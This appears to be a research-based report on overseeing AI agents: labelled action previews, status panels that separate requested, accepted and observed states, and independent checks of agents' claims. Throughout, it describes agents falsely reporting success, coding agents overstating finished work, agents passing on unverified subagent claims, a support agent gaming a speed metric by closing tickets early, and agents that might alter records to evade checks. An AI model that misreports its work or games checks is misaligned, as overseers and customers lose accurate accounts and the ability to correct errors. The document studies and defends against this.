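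*Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's gains from the same predictions could change with their format. A program that ranked the proposed actions directly, without generating any future screens, did better than one that used the world model.

None of these studies tested generated screenshots with people who had to approve an agent's action, so they cannot show whether people would benefit from such previews. They are still a reason to test previews before relying on them.

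### A procedure for using previews

*Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful pattern in its method for robots that navigate cities. The software generates a view of a proposed movement and notes what the robot should see if the movement is right. After the movement, it compares those expectations with the next real image. It records only real observations as past events, so it cannot later treat a prediction as something that happened. On recorded routes, the method raised the success rate from 77.8 to 83.4 percent.

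An approval procedure for software could follow the same order. This version is a proposal that nobody has tested with overseers:

1. Mark the preview as synthetic, inside the picture itself so that the label survives copying. It could read "Drawn by a model. The sheet has not been deleted." The label must cover the whole picture, because the unchanged parts are predictions too.
2. Show several outcomes, each with its assumption. One picture could show the totals intact "if no other sheet uses Old prices", and another could show error messages "if Summary uses it".
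3. Before executing, record what should be true afterwards, such as the values of the three totals. Save a copy of the workbook.
4. Execute the action once the overseer approves, then read the real totals from the workbook. The agent's own account of the result is no substitute.
5. Compare the real result with the preview, and halt the agent if a difference would change what the overseer should approve next. A changed total should halt it, but a differently coloured button should not.

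The alternatives in the second step should come from different assumptions, because running the same model three times might produce three images with the same mistake. Extra images also take time to generate. On Sun and colleagues' server, the median image took about 10 seconds and one in twenty took more than 36, so it makes sense to generate several only for irreversible actions.

Halting in the fifth step is too late to prevent the deletion and only stops the agent from building on the damage, so the saved copy is essential. When a copy can't help, the overseer can start with a small part of the job. If the agent wants to send 200 invoices, she can let it send one to a colleague and compare what arrives with the preview before deciding about the rest.

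## Checking a software agent's reported progress

A preview describes an action that an agent has not yet taken. Once the agent has acted, the overseer usually follows the job on a status panel that lists the steps and ticks each finished one. The software may add a tick without anyone looking at the result, but the overseer is likely to read it as an observation.

A tick added when the agent sends a request shows only a commanded state, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did. If the software waits until the receiving tool accepts the request, the tick shows that the request was valid. If it waits for the agent to report success, the tick shows a self-reported state.

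### A refund that the bank rejects

Suppose an agent handles returns for an online shop and asks a payment service to refund €80 to a customer's card.

| Time | Event | Simple panel | Panel with separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00:00 | The agent sends the request | In progress | Requested |
| Monday 10:00:02 | The payment service replies "ok" and gives a refund number | Done | Accepted |
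| Monday 10:00:10 | The agent reports "Refund complete" | Done | Accepted (agent reports complete) |
| Monday 10:01 | The agent emails the customer and closes the ticket | Done | Accepted |
| Monday 12:00 | Software reads the payment ledger, which lists the refund as pending | Done | Accepted, still pending at 12:00 |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The bank rejects the refund because the card account is closed | Done | Accepted, still pending on Monday at 12:00 |
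| Wednesday 10:00 | Software reads the ledger again and finds the rejection | Done | Contradicted |

The simple panel never changes, so the customer will probably discover the mistake before the overseer does. Showing the tick only when the agent's report arrives would delay it by eight seconds and make no other difference.

The payment service's "ok" rules out some problems, such as an invalid refund number, but not a closed account. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives an example from a simulated back office. An agent's last six calls, including four refunds and an email to the customer, all returned "ok", but the run failed because the email was missing or incomplete.

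The four labels need different evidence:

| Label | Evidence | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | A copy of the request, saved by the software that sent it | When the software sent it |
| Accepted | The receiving tool's reply, with its reference number | When the tool replied |
| Observed | The required result, in a record that the agent cannot change | When the software read the record |
| Contradicted | An entry in such a record that rules out the claim | When the software read the record, and when the agent made the claim |

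The agent's own report does not change the label. The panel can quote it beside the label, with its time.

A pending refund neither confirms nor contradicts the claim, so the claim keeps the label "accepted". The label also stays the same if the ledger is offline, but the panel should then add "could not check at 12:00". "Observed" describes the refund only at the moment the ledger was read, since a bank can later reverse a completed refund.

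Each item in a batch needs its own label. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent errors, gives the example of an agent that reports uploading five files when the tool reported three successes and two failures. A single "accepted" label for the whole batch would hide the two failures.

These labels are a proposal, and none of the studies below tested them on overseers.

### How often agents report success wrongly

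*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' closing messages with the databases the agents were supposed to change. In one case of what Advani calls "false success", an airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of one.

He analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, of which 1,730 failed. The agent wrongly claimed success in 45 percent of the failures in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail tasks, but in only 3 percent in telecom tasks.

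An overseer who reads a claim of success needs to know how often such claims are false. If every successful conversation ended with a claim of success, about 11 percent of these claims were false in airline tasks, 12 percent in retail tasks, and 0.4 percent in telecom tasks.

The telecom tasks differed in that the simulated customer could also check and change the system's state. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result. But there was only one such set of tasks, and Advani says that others are needed to establish the cause. The rates may also be out of date, because the agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which now have successors.

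A coding agent can do most of a job correctly and still not deliver it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the work never reached the pull request the user wanted updated. Overstated success made up 69 percent of the unfaithful claims in the study.

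Letting agents validate their own work may not help. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), one combination of agent and model judged all its runs successful, but human reviewers confirmed only 57 percent of them.

A panel that relies on the agent can also show too little progress. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) studied sessions in which the agent had to mark its own progress. It found that 22.7 percent stopped because a marker was missing, and only 1.6 percent because the agent declared completion too early.

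Reports may leave out important information without containing anything false. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) found that agents could supply 93.6 percent of the information about a task's state when asked, but that only 52.0 percent could be recovered from their reports. Asking questions is therefore worthwhile, but an overseer has to know what to ask, and the answers are still self-reports.

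### Whether people notice

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) studies how agents disappoint the people who delegate work to them. The researchers used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 10.3 percent of these, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it said it had.

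These figures do not measure how often agents misreport, because people post about failures selectively and cannot post about those they never notice. Mittal and colleagues therefore also showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users. Users tended to rate types of failure as more serious if they thought them harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Misreported actions were among the types they considered both serious and hard to notice.

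Users who had experienced a type of failure thought it was easier to notice than those who had not. This may be because experience teaches people what to look for, or because only those who noticed the failure know they experienced it. The study did not test whether users would notice a failure.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in three small studies with 12 people each. They used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows a web-browsing agent's steps beside screenshots and a live view of the browser. In the first study, one person believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. In another task, the agent could not find an aquarium's price for children and made up an estimate in six of twelve attempts. Only three of the six people affected noticed.

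For the third study, the researchers designed a new interface. It listed the assumptions the agent had made and the task's requirements, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Each item linked to the relevant step and screenshot. Participants judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary interface for four and the new one for the other four.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
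|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface made people faster but hardly more accurate, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. The ticks may partly explain this. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so participants in effect saw a panel of self-reports, in which a requirement the agent had mistakenly reported as met also got a green tick. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy.

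*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on an easier task. The interface shows an agent's work as a timeline, an activity feed and a list of files. Eight people used it and an existing dashboard to answer questions about finished runs, such as how long a step had taken or what files the agent had produced. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93 percent correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with the dashboard.

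This improvement helps someone who already knows what to look for. But the questions were about what the agent had done according to the trace (the record of its steps), and none required people to detect a false report. An overseer could score full marks by quickly finding the agent's statement that the refund was complete.

There is little evidence so far that showing people more of an agent's activity helps them detect false reports, though it does help them find information. The trace of the €80 refund, for example, would contain a valid request, an "ok" and a confident closing message. More detail about these would not reveal that the bank rejected the refund two days later.

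### Live oversight and later diagnosis

Canale and Soulis compared watching an agent with diagnosing its failure afterwards, using AI models in place of human overseers. They collected 62 failed runs from their simulated back office, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock. A model read each complete run, knowing that it had failed, and chose one action to replace. The researchers then restored the simulation to that point, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. The score was:

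causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the agent's original action

The subtraction matters because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

In the live version, the supervising model had access only to the run so far. It could replace one action, just before the agent did something irreversible such as issuing a refund. The researchers did not tell it whether the run would fail, and they mixed in 25 successful runs to count false alarms.

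| Model | Causal repair after the failure | Causal repair live | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 points | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol performed clearly worse live. It intervened in all 62 failing runs, but often early, and usually by making the agent read a document or an order. The agent could still make the same mistake later. An overseer can therefore intervene in the right run and still fail to prevent the error.

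The comparison covers one simulation and four models, so it does not establish that diagnosis is generally easier than live oversight, and it provides no direct evidence about people. It does suggest that an independent record could help by showing an overseer that something failed. The models that diagnosed a failure afterwards had been told there was one. An overseer can learn this from a rejected refund in the ledger, but not from a trace in which everything appears to have worked.

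### A procedure for checking claims

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, call success verifiable if people can check it with evidence from outside the model's own account. For the refund, such a check has five steps:

1. Choose a source that the agent cannot write to. The payment ledger qualifies if the agent can only send requests to the payment service. The shop's customer notes do not if the agent writes them. A separate program should make the query, and the builder should fix what counts as success before the agent starts.
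2. Query the source after the expected settling time, the time in which a successful action normally takes effect. Earlier queries can still reveal a rejection.
3. Compare the record with the claim. The refund number, amount, customer and status must all match, because another customer's refund would prove nothing.
4. Update the panel visibly. The step should change to "Contradicted: agent reported complete on Monday at 10:00, ledger shows rejected on Wednesday at 09:00", and stay marked until the overseer acknowledges it.
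5. Trace the later steps that relied on the false one. Here the agent told the customer that the money was on its way and closed the ticket. Someone must send a correction and reopen the ticket.

The fifth step is possible only if the software records which earlier results each step depends on. If it doesn't, the overseer has to review everything the agent did after 10:00 on Monday.

She should also find out why the refund has not gone through before ordering another. If the first is only slow, a second request could pay the customer twice. The new request should therefore depend on the ledger's current status, as with the version check for a stock record.

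Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested a similar procedure on a data service that stores files at several sites. Seven models had to copy a file to a named site or delete it from every site. A separate program with read-only access checked the files every three seconds for 30 seconds.

In 56 ordinary copying runs, 23 copies were not in place by the deadline. The agents reported success for 21 of these, and in 20 of those cases they had first read the state back themselves. Some copies may only have been late, since the ordinary prompt did not include the deadline. In other cases, an agent had given the site's everyday name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the request and reported no fault, but copied nothing to the intended site.

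A single independent reading was not always enough either. A check made only at the moment of the agent's report would have passed 9 of the 16 deletions that failed the full check.

In further runs, the software did not mark a task "complete" until the program had confirmed the result. If the agent had sent no valid request, the software gave it the correct identifier and had it try again. If the request was valid but the service was slow, the software waited. All 106 tasks without a deliberate fault were eventually completed, and no later observation contradicted a confirmed result. When the researchers slowed the service, the unresolved tasks ended as "unverified".

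### The cost of checking, and claims with no record

The queries take little computation, but somebody has to define success for each kind of task and give the checking program access to the records. Orzechowski and colleagues had only two kinds of task, each with a fixed template. An agent that does a different job every day would need a new definition of success for each one.

Late results also take up people's time. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds, of which 20 will never go through, and 95 percent of the good ones settle within two days. If the 20 bad refunds are still pending after two days, so are 49 good ones. A pending refund then has a 29 percent chance of being bad, compared with 2 percent at the start. Investigating all 69 by hand at five minutes each would take nearly six hours, so it makes sense for the software to query them again a few days later, before anyone investigates.

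Waiting for confirmation can delay the whole job. The agent could draft the customer's email immediately but should not write that the refund is complete. Only irreversible steps, like the rover's release of its instrument, need to wait for an "observed" state.

Checking only a sample saves money but protects fewer people. If the software checks one refund in ten, it will find about two of the 20 that failed. This is enough for a rough estimate of how often refunds fail, but about 18 customers still don't get their money.

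Some claims can't be checked against an independent source. Suppose the agent reports that it has read 40 contracts and found no unusual clauses. A log from the file server can show that it opened all 40, but not that it understood them. A person could read five of the contracts, or the builder could add one with a known unusual clause and see whether the agent finds it. Neither method verifies the claim about the other contracts, so the panel should label it "agent's report, not checked" and never replace that label with a tick.

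### A second model as the checker

Advani had five language models read agents' traces and judge whether each agent had succeeded, using several sets of instructions. He measured how well they separated false successes from real ones, with guessing scoring 0.5 and perfect separation scoring 1. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, even when the judge received the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success.

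A simple program that counted words and phrases scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Such a program could help decide which claims to check first, but it cannot determine whether a particular refund arrived. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o, so newer models might do better.

AgentGUI's automated auditor, a language model, also reads the files that the agent produced. It breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence on each, and either marks the task as solved or prompts the agent to continue. Zhao and colleagues tested it on agents of four sizes, each of which had to create 15 files from an invented patient's records. One audit raised the completion rate from 10 to 26 percent for the smallest agent, from 44 to 78 percent for the one that gained most, and from 92 to 98 percent for the largest.

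The auditor examined only runs that a scoring program had already found incomplete. The experiment therefore shows that the auditor's feedback helped agents finish, but not how often the auditor would accept a false claim of completion. The scoring program also checked only that the files existed, not that their contents were right.

A second model is more useful when it reads an independent record instead of the agent's account. For a refund, ordinary code can check the status and amount. A model could help with less clear-cut results, such as whether an email in the outbox answers the customer's question.

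### Mistaken and deceptive reports

A false report may be an honest mistake. An agent that reads "ok" and reports a complete refund may have misunderstood the reply, or it may have relied on another agent's claim. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. The main agent's confirmation is then no more reliable than the subagent's original claim.

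A report is deceptive if the agent produces it to make someone believe something false. The overseer usually cannot tell from one report whether it is deceptive, but she can check what information the agent had received when it made the claim. On Monday at 10:00, the agent had no evidence of a rejection. If it had read "rejected" on Wednesday and still reported success, a simple misunderstanding would be much less likely, and she should stop the agent and check its other claims.

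Comparing the claim with the ledger reveals a false report whether the agent was mistaken or deceptive, but only if the agent cannot influence the source. Orzechowski and colleagues did not test agents that tried to evade the check. Such an agent might alter a record it can write to, or satisfy the wording of the success condition without doing the job.

One of the posts that Mittal and colleagues collected describes a company that measured its support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Comparing the agent's reports with the ticket records would have shown no discrepancy, because the agent wrote both, so the company needed to ask customers whether their problems were fixed.
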